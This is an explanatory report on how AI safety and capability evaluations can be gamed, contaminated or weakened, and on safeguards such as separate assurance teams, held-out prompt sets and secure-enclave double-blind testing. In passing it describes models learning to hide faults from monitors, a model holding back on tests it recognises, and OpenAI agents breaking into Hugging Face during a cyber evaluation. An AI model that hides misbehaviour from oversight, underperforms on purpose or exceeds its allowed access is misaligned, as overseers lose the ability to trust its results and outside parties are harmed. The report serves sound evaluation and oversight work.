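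Bayes' rule shows what a developer gains and loses by training on a test. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test, multiplied by how many times likelier an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. In MacDermott's example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Training on the test may reduce the multiplier to 1, in which case passing gives no evidence of alignment. The developer would still do better than by only discarding models that fail if the training also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, but would do worse if it raised the share only to 30%.

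A second test, kept in reserve, can restore some of the lost evidence. Suppose a developer patches half of its failures on the first test, so that a passing model has a 16% chance of being aligned. If the developer then runs a second, equally accurate test once and discards any model that fails, the chance for a model that passes rises to about 63%. If it had patched only a tenth of the failures, the chance would rise from 35% to about 83%.

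These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes and that patching for one does not affect the other. If a patch teaches a model to hide the same fault from both tests, the second test adds nothing. Researchers could check for this by training a model against one detector and measuring how much worse the others become at finding the misbehaviour that remains.

People disagree about how much a developer should give up to keep a measure in reserve. In the discussion of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, its author points out that parents do not usually avoid teaching a child good behaviour just so that they can test for it later. Critics reply that a developer without an untouched measure cannot tell good behaviour from well-hidden misbehaviour, so some of them would keep the model's written reasoning out of training. The critics have the stronger case about release decisions,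 because whoever decides needs evidence about the model as well as a good way of training it.

### When a low score permits release

Companies also test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A low score on these tests makes release easier, so the incentive is reversed.

A high score can lead to expensive safeguards and limits on who can use a model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would at first be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The company had also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop suspicious activity. A developer whose model scored just below the threshold might avoid some of that expense and sell the model to more people.

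A developer that wants a low score can get one by running a weak test. It can give the model too little time, too few attempts, or poor tools, or it can count a refusal as proof that the model lacks the ability. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt has a 90% chance of seeing no break-in. With 20 independent attempts, that chance falls to 12%.

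The same choices that let a company raise a score for advertising can let it lower one for a safety assessment. METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete varied widely depending on how METR counted cheating. A company trying to stay below a risk threshold would prefer the smallest estimate.

If a model's training data is contaminated with questions from a test of dangerous knowledge, the model will look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. But a developer could lower the score by training the model to refuse those particular questions, or by removing their answers from its training data. The model might still be able to help with closely related questions.

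Secret questions protect against that kind of tuning but do little about weak testing. Even a thousand secret problems will show little about what a model can do if it lacks suitable tools for solving them. Evaluators of dangerous abilities therefore have to show how hard they tried to get a high score from the model. Even then, a model that recognises the test may hold back on its own.

These incentives do not prove that developers have tested weakly. Developers also have a reason to test thoroughly, because many dangerous abilities overlap with ones that customers will pay for. A company that advertises record coding scores could hardly report that its model is poor at finding security flaws. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi credits the company with admitting the self-improvement result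 instead of dodging it.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A developer can sometimes raise a safety score without doing any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with tests of general ability. They combined results from 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, using the direction in which the models' results varied most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, rating the match from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order).

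Ren and colleagues measured how strongly models' scores on safety benchmarks correlate with their general capabilities. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement in everyday situations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5%. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on both safety tests, and advertise the gains as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

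Scores on other benchmarks did not rise with capability. More capable models tended to score worse on avoiding sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user seems to prefer, with a correlation of −66.8%. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave often do not. They advised measuring the correlation for each benchmark instead of relying on that distinction, and cautioned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

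The models in that study are now old, but later work has found a similar mixture. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship was negative, so more capable models did worse.

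BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how a safety test can end up measuring reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ as their only bias result for new models. Keeping its questions secret would prevent memorisation, but the score would still depend heavily on reasoning.

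Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and Desai and colleagues predicted individual results better when they treated the two tendencies as separate traits. A developer that tunes only for refusals may therefore make its model less useful without improving its judgement.

Tests of AI agents also suggest that safety does not simply come with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relationship between models' Chatbot Arena ratings and their tendency to choose unsafe actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and among the most prone to unsafe choices. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than improvements in general capability would predict.

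One agent-safety test cannot replace another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 18 models on three such tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, did best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It was second from last on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well partly because it is incompetent.

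A developer could raise a model's score on the third test, R-Judge, without improving the model. Models read records of agents' behaviour and label each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model identifies. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

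Wang and colleagues did find some agreement between tests with similar aims. Among 19 models, those that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks in a separate test, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. The estimate is highly uncertain (range 0.17 to 0.97), but it suggests that AgentHarm measures something about willingness to help with harm that knowledge tests don't measure.

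A test meant to measure one behaviour can measure several. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a widely used collection of tests. On three of them, the average model passed 92% to 94% of the items, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. On the fourth, HarmBench, it passed 67%. Across 81 models, a single tendency to refuse could not explain the pattern of passes and failures. Predictions improved when Stewart and colleagues treated direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text as separate factors.

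HarmBench's overall score can therefore rise with little improvement on the worst dangers. Of the 398 items in the analysis, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that went from failing every copyright item to passing them all would gain 25 points overall, even if it still complied with just as many of the chemical and biological requests.

Results for each category would expose that problem, but they would also help developers overfit to a hidden test. An assurance team can avoid this by giving the detailed results to the people who decide on release and much less detail to the development team.

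## What must a developer keep apart inside the company?

Hiding a test's prompts from the people who build a model does little good if those people also grade the answers or if their manager can overrule a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, reports that developers' internal teams typically assess both a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and that outside assessors can support this work. In another report, it recommends separating the duties of assessment and development teams and making clear who is accountable for decisions based on the results.

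To keep assurance tests separate from development, a company must separate six things: the prompts, the staff, the detailed results, the timing of the tests, the power to decide on release, and the rewards. Sharing any of them with the development team can make the test results unreliable as evidence.

### Prompts, staff and results

Developers who can read the secret prompts can train on them, and may do so by accident. Google trains its models on some user interactions, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). A company that does this has to keep its own test traffic out of the training data, or a secret prompt that a tester types into the ordinary chatbot could help train the next model.

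If developers write the assurance prompts, they will tend to ask about dangers they have already thought of and probably tried to fix. It also matters who grades the answers. Suppose a company will release a model only if at most 2% of its answers to 1,000 secret prompts break the rules. A program flags 30 answers, or 3%. Reviewers dismiss 12 as false alarms, and the model passes with 1.8%. The reviewers may well be right, because such programs make mistakes. But if they also trained the model, nobody else can be confident that they judged the borderline answers fairly. Reviewers from another team would be more convincing, especially if they did not know which model had written each answer.

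The assurance team also needs a different AI grader from the one used in training, or human graders. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training that family of models partly with a "critic", an AI model that grades answers by written rules. Suppose such a critic is too lenient towards dangerous answers that open with a warning. A model trained on its grades may learn to add warnings while still giving dangerous answers. If the assurance team uses the same critic, the model will look safe even on prompts that nobody in development has seen.

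Detailed results can reveal nearly as much about a test as its prompts do, so the assurance team has to write two reports, a full one for the people deciding on release and a much shorter one for the developers.

### Timing, decisions and rewards

An assurance test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If the developers spend another two weeks making the model more helpful after it passes, the company will release a version it has not tested. But if testing starts a few days before an announced launch, a failure is very expensive and leaves little time for more than a quick patch. The company should therefore test the final candidate and leave enough time before the launch to reject it. It should also set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because people who know a model scored 3% can easily find reasons why 3% is acceptable.

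If the head of development can release a model over the testers' objections, the testers' findings are only advice. The same person could keep submitting new versions for testing until one passed, without telling anyone how many had failed.

Rewards can undo the other kinds of separation. An assurance team may have secret prompts and its own managers, but if its bonuses depend on launching on time, it gains from writing an easy test. Paying testers for every fault they find gives them a reason to count trivial ones. The safest arrangement is probably to make testers' pay and promotion independent of both the launch date and the score.

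Companies do sometimes accept the consequences of a bad result, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the public is more likely to hear about a cancelled launch than about a warning that managers overruled, so one such case is weak evidence of how often managers heed internal testers.

### What Google has disclosed about Gemini

Google's Gemini 2.5 report covers most of these elements. A group outside the model development team runs the assurance tests. It passes "high-level findings" back to the model team but keeps the prompts secret to prevent overfitting. The results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review. Expert teams set the child safety thresholds that a model must meet before launch. The report does not discuss how Google rewards its testers.

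Google's documents differ on how much power the council has. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a short public summary of the model's design, tests and known limits, says the council reviewed the assurance data and "made release decisions". The later technical report describes the council as informing those decisions. If the council only informs them, it may have to persuade someone else to stop a launch rather than stopping it itself.

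The card also shows how separation can weaken when a model is updated. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and an updated version in May. The assurance tests covered the March version across the company's safety policies, but for the May version the card reports a new assurance test only on child safety. The development team's tests covered both versions in full. For the other policies, then, the evidence about the May version came from tests that developers could tune to, though this may have been a sensible use of time for a modest update.

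Readers also cannot check how closely the two kinds of test agreed, because Google published numbers for the development tests but only descriptions of the assurance results. On the development tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the content rules slightly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro when answering text prompts, but 1.8% more often when answering prompts with images. The assurance team also found a higher violation rate for images than for other kinds of input, although it described the rate as low. Both kinds of test therefore found a weakness in handling images, which is mildly reassuring about the development tests.

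The newer cards examined here don't mention assurance evaluations. The Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025 lists development evaluations, automated and human red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and "Ethics & Safety Reviews", but not assurance evaluations or the council. The list is explicitly incomplete, so the omission doesn't prove that the tests stopped. They may have continued under another name. The Gemini 2.5 report has a sentence about child safety thresholds under assurance evaluations, and the Gemini 3 Pro card has nearly the same sentence under human red teaming.

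In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, specialists outside the development team still do the red teaming and pass only high-level findings back. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, repeats this rule. Neither document repeats the explicit promise to hold back a set of prompts. Red teamers who invent new attacks for each model have less need of a secret list, but their results are harder to compare between models, since a lower failure rate may mean only that they tried less effective attacks.

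The only content safety figures in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card come from automated tests that the company ran during development. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, violations rose by 0.10% for English text and 0.11% for other languages, and fell by 0.33% for images. These small changes suggest that little went wrong between the two models, although development tests are the most exposed to Goodhart's law.

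### A release before the results

Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On April 2, 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had completed both development and assurance evaluations before the release, and that documentation would follow. A week later Google still hadn't published a card, and Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in Seoul. When Google published a six-page card, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called its information on safety testing "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

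For those weeks the public had only Google's word that it had run the assurance tests, and could not tell whether the results had affected the decision. Nothing in the dispute shows that Google skipped a test. A company could reduce such doubts with little effort by recording the pass mark, the exact version of the model and the result, each with its date, before it decides. An auditor could check that record later without seeing any of the prompts.

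### Thresholds for severe risks

Google has a separate process for the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards, and earlier "alert thresholds" that warn when a model is getting close. Google tests checkpoints before and after release, and assesses every new frontier model before its first general release. An updated version needs another full assessment only if it is noticeably more capable and Google believes the change could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

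When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates and draws up a response plan. The plan may include moving the threshold if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable, since a threshold based on an easy test may trigger too early or too often to be useful. But if the people who want to release the model can also move the threshold, they can clear it despite the alert. The framework's governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and clearly assigned responsibilities, but does not name who may approve such a change.

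The safety margin may also have shrunk. The Gemini 2.5 report described alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, while the 2026 framework defines them as "marginally earlier". Neither document gives the size of the gap, so only the wording may have changed. If the gap is smaller, a model that scores too low on a test is more likely to reach the critical level without setting off the warning.

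### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic describes testing during development as part of its release process in the system card (a longer version of a model card) for its model Claude Opus 4.6, which has a section on "iterative model evaluations". Repeated tests can reveal a growing danger while there is still time to act, but the last round is not independent evidence if developers have responded to earlier results.

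Test results also shape the training of later Claude models. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported weaknesses in some areas of child safety. It largely fixed them by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own app, and planned to address them in future models through training. Leaving such a weakness alone to protect a test would be irresponsible. But once a company has trained against a weakness, it needs new test prompts to check whether the next model has really improved.

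The evidence on training in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview published in April, includes about three pages on the risks of contamination and "Goodharting". In September, the company's system card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reported that they matched or exceeded the older Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests. Using the same tests for successive models lets Anthropic see how quickly a dangerous ability is growing. If developers tuned models to those tests to improve their cyber skills, the scores would probably be too high, which is a safer error in a warning than scores that are too low.

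In a serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring, strengthened its alignment training, and raised the thresholds its models had to meet. It held back some larger training runs for longer. Raising the thresholds was cautious, but if the new training targeted the same tests that the thresholds apply to, models could meet them without being much safer.

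OpenAI tests its models on difficult requests from real users and from human red teamers. It reported that GPT-6 Astra handled these more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while also avoiding unnecessary refusals. Real users supply new, realistic prompts every day, but these pass through the company's own product, where developers may study them or use them for training. For these prompts to serve as an assurance test, some must go to the assurance team before any developer sees them.

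### How can developers fix what they are not told?

If testers tell a development team only that its model failed, the team cannot easily fix it. If they keep a dangerous failure secret so that the test stays uncontaminated, users may be harmed.

Developers often need only a general finding from an assurance test. Google's assurance team tested for "ungrounded inferences", in which a model guesses something about a person that a photograph cannot show, such as their level of education. The team found that the Gemini 2.5 models made such guesses more often about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin. Developers could investigate this difference with their own photographs, without seeing any from the test.

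The leakage argument for reused tests can show how much each extra detail costs. Suppose a model fails some of 1,000 secret prompts, the developers hear something about the results and repair it, and the new version passes all 1,000. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing them all by luck is (1 − *p*)^1000. When the first report carried *B* bits of information, the developers could have responded with up to 2^*B* different models, and the guarantee has to cover every one. The failure rate is then, with 95% confidence, no higher than:

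*p* = 1 − (0.05 / 2^*B*)^(1/1000)

| What the developers learned from the first test | Highest failure rate that a perfect second score leaves possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% |
| Pass or fail in each of six policy areas | 0.7% |
| The failure rate in each area, to the nearest percentage point | 3.0% |
| Which prompts failed, up to a limit of 30 | 13% |
| Which prompts failed, with no limit | 50% |

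As before, these are worst cases and assume a random sample of prompts. Even so, reporting a verdict for each policy area weakens the test's guarantee only a little, while sharing a list of failed prompts means that even a perfect second score on the same test provides almost no guarantee.

Developers who are given a general finding can write new prompts about the same risk. If they hear that the model gives dangerous advice on self-harm when the request is part of a role play, they can write 300 role plays, find the ones the model fails and train it on those. Automated red teaming makes this less work. In the method described in the Gemini 2.5 report, AI attackers generate prompts to provoke bad answers and AI judges score the attempts, producing thousands of informative examples per hour. Google uses the failures to improve both its training data and its evaluations, but the attackers and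 judges are also Gemini models, so they may miss some of the same problems as the model they test.

Writing new prompts works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. If the model fails 5% of role plays, 300 new ones will almost certainly include some failures. If it fails one in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that all 300 will pass, and the developers may conclude that the testers were wrong. Someone outside both teams can help by reading the failed prompts and writing new ones that test for the same fault but differ in subject and wording.

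Testers should sometimes give developers the prompts they used. If a model gives usable instructions for a weapon in response to one unusual request, the developers need to see that request at once. The assurance team then has to retire it and any close variants, and write replacements. This takes expert time, but releasing a model with a known and serious fault would be much worse.

Findings can also go to people who do not train the model. Google gave its assurance results to the teams that build products with Gemini, and those teams used the results to add protections such as safety filters. A filter can make a product safer quickly, but it can also overfit if its designers tune it to the failures in the report. The company therefore needs to test the model and its filter together on prompts that neither the model's trainers nor the filter's designers have seen.

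### Replacing used prompts

A secret test set becomes less reliable with reuse, even if every report is brief. Google DeepMind's index *Model cards* lists 16 cards for Gemini models published or updated between February and early November 2026. Suppose an assurance team had used the same 1,000 prompts for 16 models in a row and told the developers each time whether the model had passed in each of six policy areas. By the same formula, the next model could get a perfect score and still have a failure rate of up to 6.7%. If the team replaced all the prompts after every fourth model, that figure would never exceed 1.5%.

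Weidinger and colleagues recommend regular review of the prompts that Google DeepMind uses to attack its own models, and draw on red teaming and monitoring of released models for ideas for new prompts. Regular review keeps a test relevant as well as secret, because people find new ways to misuse a model after its release. The replacements should cover the same risks and add new ones, rather than reword the old prompts, because a model that has learned to handle a prompt may handle its paraphrase equally well.

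Changing a test makes it harder to see whether models are improving. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that the latest Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Google's text safety rules 8.6% less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the later technical report, the improvement was 0.9%. Google said it had updated the automated tests and that the figures were not comparable with earlier ones. The model had also changed, so readers cannot tell whether it had become less safe or the test more thorough.

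Testers can avoid this confusion by giving the old model the new test. If the old model fails 4% of the old prompts and 7% of the new ones, a successor that fails 5% of the new prompts has probably improved, although comparing that 5% with the original 4% would make it look worse. OpenAI (2026) did something similar in September 2026, when it added GPT-6 Astra's results on updated versions of some of its alignment tests to the model's system card.

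A company can apply the same idea when a model fails shortly before release. The assurance team randomly splits its prompts into two sets in advance, as Kaggle does, and tests the model on only the first. If the model fails, the team gives the developers a general description of the problem, they repair the model, and the team tests it on both sets. If the failure rate fell from 4% to 0.5% on the first set but was 3.5% on the second, the repair would have mostly fixed the prompts in the first set. A rate near 0.5% on both would be good evidence of a real improvement. Once the team has used the second set, it needs a new one for the next attempt.

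## How can outsiders test a model without revealing the questions?

An assurance team inside a company can run its secret prompts on the company's own computers. An outside evaluator has to either send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them, or ask for a copy of the model to test on its own machines. If the developer hands over a copy, it risks losing control of the model.

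Outsiders can keep their questions secret if anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers that don't release their weights guard them closely. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), training a leading commercial model costs tens of millions of dollars, and companies and governments increasingly see stolen weights as a danger to national security. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has given an outsider a copy of a frontier model just to keep a test secret. They report that some evaluators do get direct access to weights for tests that require it, such as studying a model's internal activity, but that these evaluators usually have close ties to the developer.

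### What a promise not to log leaves to trust

Outsiders therefore usually test private models on the developer's servers, under a contract. The developer promises "zero logging", meaning its systems will not store the evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind's announcement *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that such promises have long kept outside prompts confidential.

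A developer can break this promise by accident. The prompts arrive as readable text, and a large company has many systems that might copy them. Suppose one of those systems checks requests for misuse and saves any about nerve agents for staff to review. It would save an evaluator's weapons prompts too, unless someone had exempted them. Staff might later add the saved requests to the examples used to train the next model to refuse. The evaluator might never learn why that model did surprisingly well.

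Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they examined. This is evidence that test questions often get into training data, but not that developers break their logging promises. An outside evaluator cannot tell whether a developer has kept such a promise.

### Keeping some questions in reserve

An evaluator can limit the damage from a leak by never exposing all its questions at once. The organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in solving abstract puzzles, divide their tasks by who could have seen them. For ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of the test, they published one set of 120 evaluation tasks and kept two more sets, of 120 each, off the internet.

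The organisers use one of the unpublished sets to test commercial models on the developers' own servers. They call this set "semi-private" because each test sends the tasks to another company. They reserve the fully private set for the final ranking in the Kaggle contest, where competitors submit their programs and Kaggle runs them without an internet connection. The private tasks stay with the organisers, but a company that refuses to submit its model cannot take that test.

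MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses a similar division for AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Developers can tune their models with a set of practice prompts. MLCommons keeps a second set hidden for the official test, which it runs itself. It also has a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed.

The reserve can reveal a leak. If a model does much better on hidden prompts that MLCommons has already sent to developers' servers than on similar prompts from the reserve, the prompts already sent have probably leaked. But a reserve prompt works for this only until it is first used on somebody else's server, so the holder has to ration them. If the holder has 12,000 and uses them all on one model, the margin of error, by the formula for an unused test, is 1.2 percentage points. If it divides them into 12 lots of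 1,000, it can give each of 12 models a fresh test, but the margin for each grows to 4.3 points.

Google DeepMind (2025) also combined public and private questions in FACTS, a group of tests of factual accuracy. It published 3,513 examples, held back a private set, and defined the main score as the average accuracy on the two. This average can hide a gap between the two scores that would suggest contamination. A model that scores 90% on the public questions and 70% on the private ones gets 80%, the same as a model that scores 80% on both. Google DeepMind also makes models that take the test, and its own developers may be able to see the private questions.

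### FrontierMath and the developer who had the answers

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians, and kept nearly all of them private to prevent contamination. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

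In January 2025 Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, so some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing that OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI said it should have been more open with them. It also said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but the agreement was verbal.

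Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a developer could keep such a promise and still overfit by using the problems as a development test. People who read about the 25% score in December could not take this into account because they did not know that OpenAI had the answers.

Epoch AI's remedy was a held-out set of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. This protects the answers, but the developer can still see what kinds of problem to prepare for. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3, which solved only about 10%. That drop is weak evidence of overfitting, because the model, the amount of computing power and the selection of problems had all changed.

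A later comparison is more informative because it includes problems that OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI had added a harder group of problems, called Tier 4, giving OpenAI access to 28 and holding back another 20. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Since it did better on the held-out problems, access had probably not raised its score much. But with so few problems, a small effect could go unnoticed, and the held-out ones may have been easier.

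### How a secure enclave replaces a promise

A secure enclave is isolated hardware that runs a program on data the hardware's operator cannot read, and can prove which program ran. An evaluator and a developer can both put their secrets into one, run the test there, and take out only the results. Trask and colleagues explain how this works.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who opened the server and copied that memory would get only scrambled data. The temporary key disappears when the enclave stops.

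Attestation is the proof of which program ran. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The chip signs these fingerprints, along with a random number the evaluator has just chosen, and sends them to the evaluator. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as new. The evaluator sends its prompts only if the fingerprints match those of the software it agreed to.

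This proves that the agreed program is running, but that program might be untrustworthy. If it contains an instruction to send the prompts to the developer, the enclave will send them and still correctly certify the program. Someone therefore has to read the code first, but the developer's code may reveal how its model works, and the evaluator's code may reveal how it grades.

Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts of the code. An automatic check then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator does not learn what the hidden code computes but knows that it cannot pass on the prompts.

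The full procedure has six steps:

1. One party rents the hardware and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both parties check the signed fingerprints.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its prompts, each with the code needed to use them, over encrypted connections.
4. Each party reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it.
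5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party the two have agreed on.
6. The enclave shuts down.

### From a rehearsal to a real test

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) rehearsed a version of this in 2024 with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose PySyft software manages the uploads and approvals. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the deliberately small test. It used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public collection of biology questions in place of the institute's secret ones.

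Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the results took 71 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest agreeing on what the enclave should do. Neither organisation had put a real secret into the system, so the rehearsal could not show whether either would trust it with something valuable.

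Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such test with real secrets on August 27, 2026. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, in an enclave on Google Cloud that used a single NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. They called the test "double-blind" because neither side could see the other's secrets.

Two organisations ran tests. One was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies (Fortune, 2026). AVERI used prompts from MLCommons' reserve about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

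According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. Hiding the responses matters almost as much as hiding the prompts, because an answer about how to treat a specific poisoning reveals most of the question. Hiding them also keeps the developer from learning which prompts its model failed. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to the MLCommons prompts themselves, so they could decide how much to tell Google.

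Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot is evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but not of how safe Gemini is. A comparison with Google's own development evaluations would have been especially useful, because a much worse result on the reserve prompts would have suggested that Google had overfitted to its own tests.

The technical report gives no total cost either. It puts the extra computing at less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, not from measurements during the pilot. Trask and colleagues describe legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, much as in the rehearsal. Building the software has also been expensive. Good Ventures lists a grant of $10,943,400 over two years to OpenMined for work on PySyft and secure enclaves for testing frontier models.

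*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that OpenMined's earlier projects made routine outside scrutiny feasible. The pilot supports this claim for a small model and two willing partners. But routine testing will remain difficult as long as each new test needs its own lawyers and engineers. Larger models will also need many connected chips, and the rehearsal's organisers warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

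### How much the evaluators still had to trust Google

In principle, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. But in the pilot, the cloud company also owned the model being tested, and the evaluators had to trust the company in three other ways.

The most serious limitation is that the evaluators could not inspect all the code that runs Gemini, and the automatic check could not cover the rest. Google could not rewrite the software to use only open-source functions without far more engineering than the project allowed. If the unseen code had contained a way to send prompts out, attestation would not have revealed it, so the evaluators still had to rely on Google's good faith for this part of the software. There is no sign that the code did contain one, and Google told AVERI about the problem before AVERI accepted the arrangement.

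Google also supplied the enclave's operating system. Its source code is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild the exact version that ran to check that its fingerprint matches, because building it requires Google's private signing keys. Finally, a Google service signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all three limits and plan to work on them.

Some of this dependence is avoidable. The 2024 rehearsal ran on Microsoft's cloud rather than on computers owned by Anthropic or the UK institute, and Microsoft and NVIDIA services checked the attestation. A neutral host would remove the developer from two of the three roles, though it would not solve the problem of unseen code. Developers may be reluctant to put their most valuable models on a rival's computers, although enclaves are designed to protect data from the computer's owner.

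Researchers have also extracted secrets from earlier kinds of enclaves by measuring side effects of a computation or deliberately causing hardware faults. Manufacturers learned from those attacks, but an evaluator with prompts about biological weapons should still plan for a leak. Google, OpenMined and the evaluators wrote the technical report together, so it would be valuable for independent experts to make a serious attempt to break into the system.

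Attestation identifies the software, but Trask and colleagues do not describe a check that the uploaded weights matched those Google provides to customers. Without one, a developer could upload a version made more cautious for the test, much as Meta entered a customised Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena. The enclave could record a fingerprint of the weights, and an auditor could compare it with a fingerprint of the model on sale.

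Even with these limits, the arrangement is better than a no-logging contract. A developer that wanted to read the prompts would have to plan ahead and hide a way to do it in its software. The more common danger is probably an ordinary logging system that copies prompts because nobody has configured it not to, and an enclave that shuts down after the test protects well against that.

### Who checks a secret test?

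Encrypting test questions keeps them secret, but it also makes faulty ones harder to find. Outsiders could challenge SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tasks.

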